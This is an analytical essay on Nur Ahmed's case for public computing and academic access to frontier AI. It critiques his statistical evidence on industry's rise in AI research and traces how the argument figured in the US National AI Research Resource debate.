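# Nur Ahmed's case for public computing and academic access to frontier AI

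## What Ahmed proposes and why

Nur Ahmed is a professor of strategy at the University of Arkansas who studies how large companies came to lead research in artificial intelligence. He and his coauthors argue that a few firms now hold most of what modern AI research needs, and that governments should help university researchers with computing power, data and the money to stay in their jobs. Ahmed was a software engineer for Samsung's research arm in Bangladesh, India and South Korea. He later earned a doctorate in strategy at Ivey Business School in Canada and held a postdoctoral post at MIT. His profile page at MIT FutureTech, a research group, lists him as an affiliate professor and gives his overarching research question as how firms can develop a new technology in a socially beneficial way while keeping their competitive advantage. As a management scholar, he focuses on who holds which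 resources and says little about how to run a public computing service.

The case rests mainly on three texts. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), which Ahmed wrote with Muntasir Wahed, then at Virginia Tech, used two decades of conference papers to argue that unequal access to computing power was pushing lower-ranked universities out of AI research. In March 2023, Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson, a research lead at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE), published a short policy article in the journal Science. Its central warning, quoted in MIT IDE's announcement, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, was that "public interest alternatives for important AI tools may become increasingly scarce". Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* presents much of the same data with a longer list of remedies. Its latest reference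 dates from November 2023.

A few terms recur in all three. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it works through examples. Those examples are the training data, and for a large language model they can run to trillions of word fragments. "Compute" is the computing power used to train and run a model. Most of this work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games and animation that turned out to suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. Public compute is computing power that a government pays for and researchers use free or at low cost. The main American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers researchers compute, data and tools.

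The imbalance that worried Ahmed in 2020 remains. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

### From expensive equipment to a narrower agenda

The reasoning starts with a simple model from the economics of science. Ahmed and Wahed treat an organisation's research output as a function of five inputs:

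KP = f(knowledge, skills, materials, equipment, effort)

KP stands for knowledge production, which can be measured by counting published papers. They assume that each input has a positive marginal product, meaning that more of it raises output if the other four stay the same. An organisation need not own every input, since a university without the right machines can work with a firm that has them.

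Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large datasets, made two of these inputs far more expensive. According to Ahmed and Wahed, AI researchers before 2012 mostly used the same general-purpose processors and competed on the quality of their ideas. That year a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet contest, a test of how well programs recognise objects in photographs, with results that surprised even the organisers. OpenAI estimated that the compute used to train the best-known models doubled every 3.4 months from then on, compared with about every two years before. Large firms began to design their own chips. Ahmed and Wahed compare the estimated $35 million cost of training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, with the $90 million annual budget of Carnegie Mellon's robotics laboratory, which they call the largest in the world.

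The same firms have an advantage in both data and skilled people. A company with a huge user base collects data just by operating. WhatsApp users, for example, sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, according to the Brookings article. Skills matter more than usual because researchers only partly understand why deep learning works, so much of the know-how comes from experience and isn't in textbooks. Firms can outbid universities for the people who have it.

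Ahmed and Wahed therefore predict that organisations that cannot pay will fall behind. They support this with cases in which lower costs helped less elite institutions catch up. Bitnet, an early version of the internet, made it cheaper to collaborate at a distance, and mid-ranked universities gained more from it than elite ones did. It is a reasonable guess, by symmetry, that an expensive tool would widen the gap, and they go on to test this statistically. However, the model predicts only the direction of the effect, which limits its use for policy. A government could not use it to work out how much research a thousand GPUs would buy, or whether the GPUs would do much good in a department whose deep learning specialists have already left for industry.

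The last step in Ahmed's argument is that who does the research affects which questions get studied, and his argument for this changed over time. In 2020 Ahmed and Wahed admitted that they had no concrete evidence of how industry's presence would affect the future of AI. Much of their concern was about who the researchers were. They argued that firms and elite universities draw their researchers from a narrow part of society, and that a narrow group is more likely to miss ways a system fails minorities.

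By 2023 Ahmed's case focused mainly on commercial motives. The Science article grants that profit often aligns with the public interest, but compares AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where investment neglects the needs of poorer countries. The Brookings article says firms might automate jobs when tools that help workers would be better for society. Ahmed described a less obvious influence in an interview for MIT's business school, reported in Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. He said that if industry's benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, prevail, postdoctoral researchers are likely to follow industry's lead "instead of thinking about things differently".

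Ahmed has since gathered evidence on this step. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2026) compares what firms and leading US universities publish on "responsible AI", meaning the ethical, social and legal side of the technology. The firms' papers concentrate on technical matters such as explaining a model's outputs, while academics write more about human rights, ethics and effects on society. At the main AI conferences, however, the two groups' themes are largely similar. This may be because academics already follow industry's agenda, as Ahmed fears, or because both groups find the same problems interesting. Comparing topics cannot show which explanation is right, or whether academics with more compute would use it to study the neglected subjects.

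### The remedies in each text

Ahmed and Wahed devote only a few paragraphs of their 2020 paper to remedies. They write tentatively that governments "may have to step up". They endorse a national research cloud, which Stanford computer scientists were already promoting, and suggest that governments release data they own. The later texts keep both ideas and add to them.

| | Ahmed and Wahed, 2020 | Science article, 2023 | Brookings article |
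|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | National research cloud | Public research cloud; countries pool resources | Cloud computing for academics and startups, with NAIRR as a start |
| Data | Release of publicly owned data | Public datasets, above all where no commercial interest exists yet | Public investment in data |
| People | No specific remedy | Salaries and research funds to keep top researchers in universities | The same, plus more open immigration and a more diverse workforce |
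| Industry's systems | No specific remedy | Academics need access, or the means to build competing models | Resources and access for outside experts to audit the most consequential systems |
| Who should benefit | Non-elite universities and startups | Academia, including its top researchers | Academia, including its top researchers, and startups |

The 2020 remedies cover equipment and materials but not skills, another of the five inputs, even though the same paper describes at length how firms hire scientists away. The Science article adds a remedy for skills, modeled on the Canada Research Chairs Program, which provides salaries and research money for selected academics. It also acknowledges that public datasets will be hard to build, since modern training sets can contain billions of documents, and so gives priority to data that no company has an immediate reason to collect.

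The reason for pooling resources is that many countries could not afford to build a competitive AI system alone. A question in the article is whether they can find enough like-minded partners to build AI that reflects their own priorities. As an example, Ahmed described to Eastwood an international collaboration similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He expected it to produce models trained on larger and more varied data, and to reach talented people around the world who lack mentors.

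Two of the Brookings article's proposals, more immigration and greater diversity, go well beyond compute. If more AI specialists come to the United States, universities that are always outbid might still be able to hire good ones. The case for diversity rests on research in other fields, such as a finding that women scientists produced more biomedical patents concerned with women's health. The article also calls the $2.6 billion then planned for NAIRR over six years modest compared with industry spending.

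According to the same article's disclosure, Accenture, Microsoft, IBM, the philanthropic funder Good Ventures, the National Science Foundation and two MIT defence-related programmes support MIT's FutureTech project, the research group behind the article. The authors state that they received no other financial support for it. It is hard to say which way corporate funding would bias the article. It criticises the dominance of companies like Microsoft, which suggests independence, but Microsoft also sells cloud computing, and a government that buys cloud time for academics may buy it from Microsoft. According to the Science article, industry has supported efforts to raise public investment in AI.

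### Auditing industry or building alternatives

In their Science article, Ahmed and his coauthors want academia to have enough capability to audit or monitor industry's models, or to produce alternative models designed with the public interest in mind. They explicitly reject the goal of restoring universities' old share of the field, as Eastwood also reports.

The two halves of that goal could differ greatly in cost. The article's example of an audit is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study, which documented gender and racial bias in commercial face recognition systems. They tested products that companies already sold, so their study is better evidence for the value of access than for the value of compute. But Thompson told Eastwood in an interview that one way to audit a model for fairness is to build a different model and compare the two, which takes resources. According to the Science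 article, some abilities, and some faults such as toxic language, seem to appear or worsen only as models grow. A researcher restricted to small models would then never observe them.

Both points are sound, but they apply fully only where companies keep outsiders away from their large models. With good access, an academic could study a large model's faults without training one. Building a public alternative to a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, would require training a large model. In remarks to Nature that appear in the University of Arkansas' *Walton Professor Featured for Research on AI Development and Public Supercomputing*, Ahmed said that academics can train models as large as industry's only with access to resources like Frontier, a US government supercomputer that ranks among the fastest in the world. A government would need quite different budgets for auditing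 models and for building a rival one, and the goal stated in the Science article doesn't specify which to pursue.

### Could universities leave applied work to firms?

One objection is that universities do not need industrial quantities of compute. In many sciences, universities do the basic research and firms develop the applications, and people don't consider this a crisis. Ahmed and Wahed took this possibility seriously in 2020. They cited evidence that academics who work with industry see more follow-on research, apparently because each side specialises. They wrote that academia and industry might come to focus on different kinds of problems, and mentioned a debate at AAAI 2020, a leading AI conference, over whether academics should concentrate on problems of no immediate interest to industry.

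The 2023 texts are much less receptive, and argue that basic and applied research overlap in AI. The political scientist Donald Stokes named this kind of overlap "Pasteur's quadrant", after Louis Pasteur, whose work on pasteurisation was both basic and applied. The Science and Brookings articles give the example of the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. Researchers at Google Brain developed it in 2017 as basic research, and companies put it into their models almost immediately. Thompson told Eastwood that in medicine a university can identify a new drug target at reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to a company, but that AI work is harder to divide because anyone who wants to add a function to ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model.

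The transformer shows that a company can do basic research and profit from it quickly. It does not show that a university could not have made the same discovery, or that such discoveries always need a company's budget. Those claims depend on the argument's other premise, that important phenomena appear only at large scale. That premise is plausible for research on what the biggest models can do and how they fail. It is weaker for new algorithms and theory, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that academics have often benefited from working with limited resources and produced ideas that others later scaled up. The overlap between basic and commercial research is a good reason to keep some academics at the frontier, but a weaker reason to equip every department for it.

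### From non-elite universities to academia as a whole

Ahmed's account of which academics need help changed between 2020 and 2023, without much comment. In 2020, Ahmed and Wahed defined elite universities as the top 50 in the QS world ranking and found that these had gained ground alongside the big technology firms, while universities ranked 201 to 500 had lost it. Their remedies followed from that finding, since free data and cheap compute help most where money is short. The 2023 Science and Brookings articles usually treat "academia" as a single party facing industry, and one of their new remedies is money to keep its top researchers.

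These aims can conflict. Top researchers tend to work at top universities, so a fund that matches corporate salaries would probably spend much of its budget at the universities that came out ahead in the 2020 study. A public cloud could have a similar effect if it awarded computing time to the strongest proposals, because well-staffed departments write strong proposals. Universities as a group would gain on industry, but the gap between Stanford and a university ranked 400th would grow. Ahmed partly answers this concern. He told Eastwood that when academics leave for industry, fewer remain to train the next generation, so those who stay benefit others as well as themselves. But their own students would benefit first. The three texts contain no rule for dividing a fixed budget between the two aims, which any real programme has to have.

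Ahmed's later writing has shifted its focus to companies. In his summary of the responsible-AI study, *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed (2024) wrote that industry urgently needed to deepen its work on the subject and suggested that existing incentives might not be enough. The January 2026 revision by Ahmed and colleagues is milder and gives more credit to companies such as IBM, Google and Microsoft, which publish on responsible AI at rates that match those of elite universities. Both the summary and the revision's abstract call for companies to do more of this research in public. Neither repeats the call for public compute, although the 2026 text still describes data, computing power and talent as "largely concentrated within AI firms".

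## What the statistical studies show

Ahmed's proposals depend on the claim that the rising cost of computing power pushed part of academia out of AI research. The main evidence for this is the 2020 conference study. It is fairly convincing about which organisations became more or less prominent in the field after 2012, but much less convincing about why.

### Who gained and who lost after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held from 2000 to 2019. Conference papers are a reasonable source because they count heavily towards tenure in computer science. Ten of the conferences deal with AI, including NeurIPS for machine learning and CVPR for computer vision. The other 47 cover fields that deep learning had affected much less, such as mobile computing and the theory of algorithms. Ahmed and Wahed compare the periods before and after the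 ImageNet result of 2012. That result was a surprise, so firms and universities are unlikely to have rearranged their research in advance.

The simplest test would compare how the two sets of conferences changed after 2012. That works only if both had been following parallel trends until then, which Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm. They turned to a version of synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened without an event. It combines data from the 47 other conferences into an artificial counterpart for each AI conference, fits it to the real one's record before 2012 and projects it forward. The gap between the real and projected numbers of papers is the estimated effect of deep learning's rise. The equation is:

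Yᵢₜ = δᵢₜθᵢₜ + x′ᵢₜβ + λ′ᵢfₜ + αᵢ + ηₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the number of papers that one group, such as the top 50 universities, published at conference i in year t. The switch δ equals 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onwards and 0 otherwise, so θ is the effect of interest. The term x′β adjusts for the conference's total number of papers. The term λ′f captures trends that affect all conferences to different degrees, where f represents the trends and λ is how strongly they affect conference i. The remaining terms are a constant for each conference (α), a constant for each year (η) and random error (ε).

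The large technology firms are the 46 on the 2018 Fortune Global 500 list. In the first column of figures below, a paper counts once for a group if at least one author belongs to it, and the figures are averages over the ten AI conferences and the years from 2012. The second column divides the credit for each paper among its authors and their employers.

| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year | Same, with credit divided |
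|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (no clear change) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (no clear change) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The losses are relative to what the model predicts for a conference of its size, so a group of universities can publish more papers than before and still show a loss. The averages also don't show how steeply the effect for technology firms rose. It was small until about 2014 and reached roughly 180 papers per conference in 2019.

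Ahmed and Wahed put the loss for ranks 301 to 500 at 25%, dividing 5.6 papers by the group's average of 22. But that average covers all 57 conferences, and AI conferences can be much larger than most. *Irresponsible AI*, a review of big technology companies' influence by Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025), reports that NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019. The average conference in the 2020 data published 189 a year. The group's normal output at an AI conference is therefore probably above 22, and its proportional loss below 25%. The same calculation for ranks 201 to 300 gives a loss of about 70%, which is hard to believe and suggests that the denominator is wrong.

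Ahmed and Wahed ran two placebo tests to check whether the method finds effects where there should be none. In one, they treated two software engineering conferences as if deep learning had transformed them, and found no jump in technology firms' papers. In the other, they moved the event's date to 2009 and found no significant effect before 2012 (p = 0.34). Both tests concern technology firms, so they are stronger evidence for the firms' rise than for the universities' decline.

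The decline also depends a little on which ranking is used. With the US News ranking instead of QS, the gain for the top 50 halves to 19 papers, and the loss for ranks 301 to 500 is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The loss of 14 or 15 papers for ranks 201 to 300 appears with both rankings and with QS's 2011 list, which predates the ImageNet result.

When credit for each paper is split, universities ranked 51 to 200 also lose ground. Under the ordinary count, a university ranked 80th gets full credit for a paper that one of its professors wrote with nine people at Google. However, the shares in each paper add up to one and the model holds the number of papers constant, so any gain for firms must appear as a loss for others. The result is good evidence about shares of conference papers, but it can't show whether the universities that lost share did less research or published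 it elsewhere.

The study has another weakness, which Ahmed and Wahed partly acknowledge. If deep learning led companies to move staff into AI from other fields, such as databases, that move would have reduced corporate papers at the comparison conferences and made the firms' gain in AI look too big. They reply that companies were publishing less research in general, so a rise in AI goes against the trend. That is true, but companies could still have moved staff into AI from those other fields.

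Most of the firms' gain came from working with universities. Joint papers rose by 41 per conference per year, while papers by firms alone rose by only 8. The 41 included 26 with a top-50 university and 4 with one ranked 301 to 500. Until 2019, then, the divide was mostly between firms and their elite university partners on one side and everyone else on the other.

### Was compute the cause?

Ahmed and Wahed connect these changes to compute using OpenAI's estimates of the computing power used for each year's best-known models. After 2012, a rise of one standard deviation in this measure is associated with 29 more papers per conference per year for firms and 4 more for top-50 universities. Universities ranked below 100 published fewer papers as the measure rose.

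The measure is a single number per year for the whole field, so it doesn't show how much compute any particular university had. Salaries for AI specialists and the size of datasets were growing over the same period, and putting either into the equation would probably give a similar result. The regression therefore can't separate the effect of compute from that of talent or data.

The analysis of abstracts from the AAAI conference is more informative because it compares groups directly. Technology firms used the most deep learning vocabulary, and both they and elite universities mentioned GPUs more often than universities ranked 301 to 500. The lower-ranked universities wrote more about computational cost and older methods, such as support vector machines. Either a shortage of chips or a shortage of people who know deep learning would produce this pattern.

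Better evidence comes from comparing research topics. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined about 1.2 million publications on the 25 largest machine learning topics between 2012 and 2021. They counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts. A 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of a topic's papers that came from purely academic teams. The fall was 2.4% in natural language processing and 2.8% in language modelling. The academic share therefore fell most in the kind of research that led to today's chatbots. However, "purely academic" excludes professors who continued this research with a company coauthor.

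Academics also built few large models. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022. Companies alone built 16 of them, and universities alone built one. Many academics studied models that companies had trained. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied or used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

The retreat was greatest where compute mattered most, which makes compute a more plausible cause. The study isn't entirely independent evidence, because Thompson is a coauthor and Ahmed took part in discussions of the work. Besiroglu and colleagues also name causes that GPU funding wouldn't remove. Large clusters need dedicated engineers, whereas one doctoral student or a small team does much of the research at universities. Academics are also less interested than firms in small improvements to a well-explored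 method, so some of the gap reflects choice.

A larger limitation is that all of these findings are evidence of a problem, and none shows whether public compute would fix it. No university in the 2020 study received extra compute. The ImageNet result made compute more valuable to everyone at once, while a public programme gives more of it to selected researchers. Testing the effect of such a programme would require comparing universities that received compute with similar ones that didn't. Ahmed and Wahed nevertheless call their results "the first concrete evidence" that government intervention may be necessary.

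They rely on research about other inputs for that. Agrawal and Goldfarb found in 2008 that Bitnet helped mid-ranked universities most by making collaboration easier. Ding and colleagues found in 2010 that information technology helped women and scientists outside elite universities most. Nagaraj and colleagues found in 2020 that wider access to data brought in researchers from more places, working on more varied topics.

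These studies support the general idea that cheaper inputs narrow gaps, and the last one directly supports Ahmed's call for public datasets. They are less useful as a guide to compute. Many people can use the same dataset, but an hour on a GPU goes to only one team, so the effect of public compute on the gap depends on who gets it.

Extra compute might also change what academics study. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed AI preprints and found that work involving companies covers a narrower range of topics than academic work and has more influence. Company researchers concentrate on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute, and give less attention to other methods, ethical questions and uses in fields like health. Ahmed cites an earlier version of this study as a reason for concern about industry's lead. But if academics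 explore other methods partly because they can't afford industry's, cheap GPUs might draw them towards deep learning and reduce the variety that makes their work valuable.

### The 2023 measurements

The Science article measured the imbalance in other ways, and people still quote its figures, which run to about 2021. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Industry's share of the ten largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. By 2021, industry's image-classification models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academia's. Across 20 benchmarks, companies or company-university teams held the lead 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. This last comparison counts joint work as industry's, and industry's share was already high before 2017.

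Two of these measures use the number of parameters to stand for computing power. The two are related, but for an ordinary language model the compute needed for training is roughly:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments in the training data

Parameter count is at best a rough guide to compute, because a model trained on ten times as much text as another of the same size needs about ten times the compute. A model with 29 times the parameters therefore does not necessarily use 29 times the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues instead compared the hardware that researchers reported in NeurIPS papers from 2021. Teams with industry authors used machines about five times as powerful on average, and around 30% of those teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team. This gap is smaller than the 29-fold gap in parameters, though a sample of conference papers would miss most of the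 largest commercial projects.

Spending is even harder to compare. The Science article sets more than $340 billion of worldwide industry spending on AI in 2021 against $1.5 billion from US government agencies outside defence. The first figure covers every country and includes much commercial investment that isn't research, while the second leaves out the US military and all other governments, so the ratio of more than 200 to 1 means very little. The article has better comparisons. Within the European Union, private sources supplied 67% of AI investment and public sources 33%. Alphabet spent $1.5 billion in 2019 on DeepMind alone, as much as all those US agencies together allocated in 2021. The DeepMind figure is more useful for Ahmed's case because it concerns a single research laboratory.

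### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Companies now build almost all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, and companies and universities produced five together. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, partly for record-breaking results, which favours organisations that can afford to pursue such results, but only a very strong bias could explain a ratio of 87 to one.

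Hiring of new AI PhDs, by contrast, has shifted toward universities. Industry's share of these graduates in the United States and Canada peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The number hired by companies barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. In November 2025, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still cited the 2020 figure of 70% as evidence that industry extracts talent from universities. The newer numbers weaken that argument, and with it the most urgent version of Ahmed's case for paying researchers to stay. They cover only new graduates, though, so established professors may still be leaving.

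Published papers have also become a poorer measure of who leads. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a separate count, consistent with the 2020 study, in which big technology companies' share of papers at NeurIPS and ICML, another machine learning conference, rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. But industry had only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022, and Stanford HAI attributes 68% of all AI publications in 2024 to academia. This is more likely because companies now publish less of what they know than because universities have caught up. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without their training code. If someone repeated the 2020 study on recent papers, universities might appear to recover even as they fell further behind in building models.

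Parameter counts have the same problem. Several leading companies no longer disclose them, so the reported figures have stayed near one trillion for three years while estimates of training compute kept rising.

### Can academics rely on open-weight models?

Companies also release some models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model. If these models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, perhaps academics don't need the compute to train their own.

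The gap in quality between the best closed and open models is small. Stanford HAI tracks it with scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The closed model led by 174 points in May 2023, by 7 in August 2024 and by 49 in March 2026. Stanford HAI's report gives the latest gap as 3.4%, but percentages aren't very meaningful on this scale. Under the chess rating formula that inspired the scores, a 49-point lead means voters would prefer the closed model about 57% of the time, compared with 73% for the 2023 lead.

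Open weights weaken Ahmed's argument that academics without resources can't study what appears only in large models. Academics can examine a large model's internal workings, test it for bias and retrain it for a new purpose without paying for the original training. They still need GPUs, since the biggest open models don't fit on an ordinary computer, but far fewer than it takes to build such a model. For much academic research, the case for public computing is now a case for a moderate amount of compute spread over many groups.

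Open weights are less useful for studying how training shaped a model. To learn whether a fault comes from the training data, researchers need the data and often have to retrain the model with a change. Only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 had fully open training code. Academics also depend on what companies decide to release. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a release can steer outside researchers towards topics that interest the company and make the company's design choices standard in the field. Researchers can learn little about a closed model by auditing an open competitor, and 45 of the 95 models were available only through an interface that the developer controls.

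The remaining argument is for training models in the public interest, which may also cost less than the Science article implied. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. These benchmarks don't cover everything a frontier model can do, but the result suggests that a public effort could build a useful model at well below industry's scale, and that money for data and the people to prepare it might matter as much as money for chips.

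## How the argument figured in the debate over US public compute

When Ahmed and Wahed published their 2020 paper, American universities were already campaigning for public compute, and the bill that became the first law on the subject was before Congress. The paper supplied the campaign with figures, mostly about the gap between rich and poor universities, but the campaign's central idea did not come from it.

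### A campaign older than the paper

The campaign began at Stanford in 2019. Stanford HAI persuaded the presidents and provosts of 22 leading universities to sign a joint letter to the President and Congress, but held the letter back when the pandemic arrived. John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who led the institute, published the proposal anyway in March 2020, in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). They asked for a federal task force to set up a National Research Cloud, which would give academics affordable computing, secure access to government datasets and expert help. As an example of research that academics could not afford, they cited Meena, a Google chatbot that took nearly $1.5 million of computing to train.

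Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich introduced the task force bill in June 2020. Congress passed it in December as part of the annual defence bill, and it became law in January 2021. Ahmed and Wahed's paper is dated 22 October 2020, so it cannot have inspired the proposal or the task force bill. It could in principle have helped the bill through its last two months, but Stanford's lobbying is a much better documented reason for its success. Ho, King and colleagues (2021) disclose in *Building a National AI Research Resource* that the university lobbied Congress for the act. One of them, Russell Wald, built a coalition of universities, civil society groups and companies to support it.

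Ahmed and Wahed credited the idea to others and offered their results as evidence for it, so their influence depends on whether the programme's designers used that evidence.

### How Stanford used the 2020 study

Stanford used the argument. In early 2021 the university brought together students of law, engineering, computer science, economics and business to work out how a research cloud should operate. According to Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021), the aim was to give the new task force a report that would make its job easier. Ho and colleagues published the result, a long blueprint, that October.

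The chapter that makes the case for the cloud cites Ahmed and Wahed three times. Two citations support figures about inequality among universities. Since 2012, large technology firms and the top 50 universities had published five times more papers per AI conference than universities ranked 200 to 500. Firms also collaborated six times more with the top 50 than with universities ranked 301 to 500. The other citation supports the broader claim that academics are increasingly unable to compete at the frontier.

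The two figures describe who publishes and with whom, which the 2020 study measured best. But Ho and colleagues also repeat the study's weakest step, naming compute as the cause, when they call the gap an "internal compute divide across universities".

The blueprint may draw on the study more than its notes indicate. Ho and colleagues repeat Ahmed and Wahed's comparison of AlphaGo Zero's training cost with the budget of Carnegie Mellon's robotics laboratory, and take the budget from the same newspaper article. But they give a lower training cost, more than $25 million, and cite Nature for it, so they evidently looked up that number themselves.

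The blueprint includes a rule for dividing compute among academics, which Ahmed's texts do not. Ho and colleagues would give a basic amount to everyone whom a US university authorises to lead research projects, which means most faculty. Those who need more would compete for it. They decided against limiting the cloud to AI specialists because those specialists are few and work mainly at universities that already have good access.

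This rule suits the 2020 findings better than a pure competition would, since a researcher at a university ranked 400th would get the basic amount without having to compete with Stanford. How much that would help depends on the size of the amount, which Ho and colleagues leave to further study. Ahmed and Wahed also wanted to help startups, but Ho and colleagues exclude them, arguing that millions of small businesses might qualify and that commercialisation isn't the part of American AI that needs support.

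The technology news site *VentureBeat* also covered the study. A summary of that coverage in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) presents the earlier call for a national public cloud as a remedy for the compute divide. This is evidence that people connected the study with the policy, but not that the study changed the policy.

### Would public compute strengthen the cloud companies?

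Some of those most worried about industry's dominance opposed the research cloud. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sought comments on the government's plans from July to October 2021, through its *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021). The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, which study the social effects of technology, sent a joint reply, also titled *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021). They agree with Ahmed that a few companies control the computing power, data and skilled people behind modern AI. They don't cite him, and they draw the opposite conclusion about public compute.

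They argue that no institution independent of the large technology companies could build and maintain enough computing power in the short or medium term, so the government would have to rent it from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Public money would pay to expand these companies' systems, and researchers would come to depend on their software as well as their machines. This would make the companies harder to regulate. A programme meant to spread power over AI would concentrate it, at a time when the Biden administration had promised to act against monopolies.

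Much of the support for this came from the programme's own advocates. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had recommended public-private partnerships to avoid the starting costs of a government data centre. Etchemendy had told a reporter from Science that it would be "a huge mistake" to build something like a supercomputer centre, because it would soon be obsolete. A senior executive at Amazon's cloud business had praised the proposal and recommended Amazon's services for it. AI Now and Data & Society see such support from industry as a warning.

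They wanted the task force to recommend instead that the government expand the AI research institutes, into which the National Science Foundation had already put $220 million, and end companies' share in funding them. They also proposed scholarships for underrepresented students, fellowships to place social researchers in federal agencies, and forums where the communities that AI harms most could influence its design. They pointed out that lawyers, historians and anthropologists have made important contributions to the study of AI, and that much of this work needs no GPUs.

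This last point has some force, because research on the social and ethical subjects that firms neglect, such as how a company came to dominate a market, usually benefits more from funding for salaries than from computing power. But some of the scrutiny Ahmed has in mind does require computing power, such as testing whether a change in the training data would remove a model's bias.

The claim that no independent machines were possible was too strong. Ho and colleagues describe several that already existed, including supercomputers at US national laboratories, Japan's Fugaku and Canada's national research computing service. To address the problem of dependence, their blueprint recommends that the government buy cloud time at first, because this is quick and researchers know the software, while testing publicly owned machines as a long-term replacement. Owning is cheaper, on hardware costs alone,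 when the machines are in nearly constant use. Etchemendy, whose institute commissioned the blueprint, had called public ownership a mistake nine months earlier.

Brittany Smith of Data & Society, who signed the objection, attended a feedback session on the blueprint in August 2021. People from AI Now who asked not to be named also attended. Ho and colleagues list the worry about large platforms among the criticisms they took seriously and say it influenced their interest in public ownership. They also concede that the cloud "would not categorically prevent or shift the centralization of power" in the industry, and leave that task to antitrust law and other policies.

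This is a reasonable reply on ownership, but a pilot is a small commitment. If the rented service worked well and researchers grew used to it, the government would have little reason to pay for a replacement, as AI Now and Data & Society feared. Contractors would build the public machines, so some of the money would go to technology companies either way. Stanford also had an interest in the outcome, since its institute received money and computing support from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ho and colleagues disclose this and state that no donor had any part in the work.

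Ahmed's remedies don't settle who should own the computers, since the cloud computing he calls for could run on rented or publicly owned machines. His remarks about the Frontier supercomputer and CERN point towards public ownership, but they were mainly about scale and don't answer the objection. He needs an answer more than most advocates do, because he wants academics to scrutinise the companies that would rent them the computers.

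### From the 2023 plan to the 2026 bill

The task force began work in June 2021 with 12 members from government, universities and private organisations, including Li and Andrew Moore, who ran Google Cloud's AI division. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force (2022) warned of a "growing resource divide" and wrote that access to computing power and data was too often limited to large technology companies and well-resourced universities. The same two groups had gained ground in the 2020 study.

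The NAIRR Task Force published its final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. It estimated that NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion would go to computing, data and other resources, with a new investment of $750 million every two years to keep the equipment up to date. A central body would coordinate the service for $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside providers would run the machines. The task force wanted a mix of computing clusters, supercomputers and commercial cloud services. It also included startups and small businesses among the users, which Ahmed had wanted but the Stanford blueprint had not proposed.

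None of the plan's 55 notes cites Ahmed. The task force cites the NSCAI's final report of March 2021 for the statement that access to computing and data had become concentrated in large firms, well-resourced universities and national laboratories. Ho and colleagues quote a passage from that report about a "compute divide" that left "middle- and lower-tier universities" without the resources for cutting-edge research. Ahmed and Wahed had introduced the phrase "compute divide" five months earlier, in an abstract that also mentions mid-tier and lower-tier universities. The similarity suggests that someone at the commission had read the paper or an account of it, in which case Ahmed's findings reached the task force indirectly. But shared vocabulary is weak evidence, and other people were discussing unequal access to compute at the time.

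Ahmed's two later policy articles appeared after the plan, so they could not have affected it. Instead, the Brookings article takes its budget figure for NAIRR from the government's plans.

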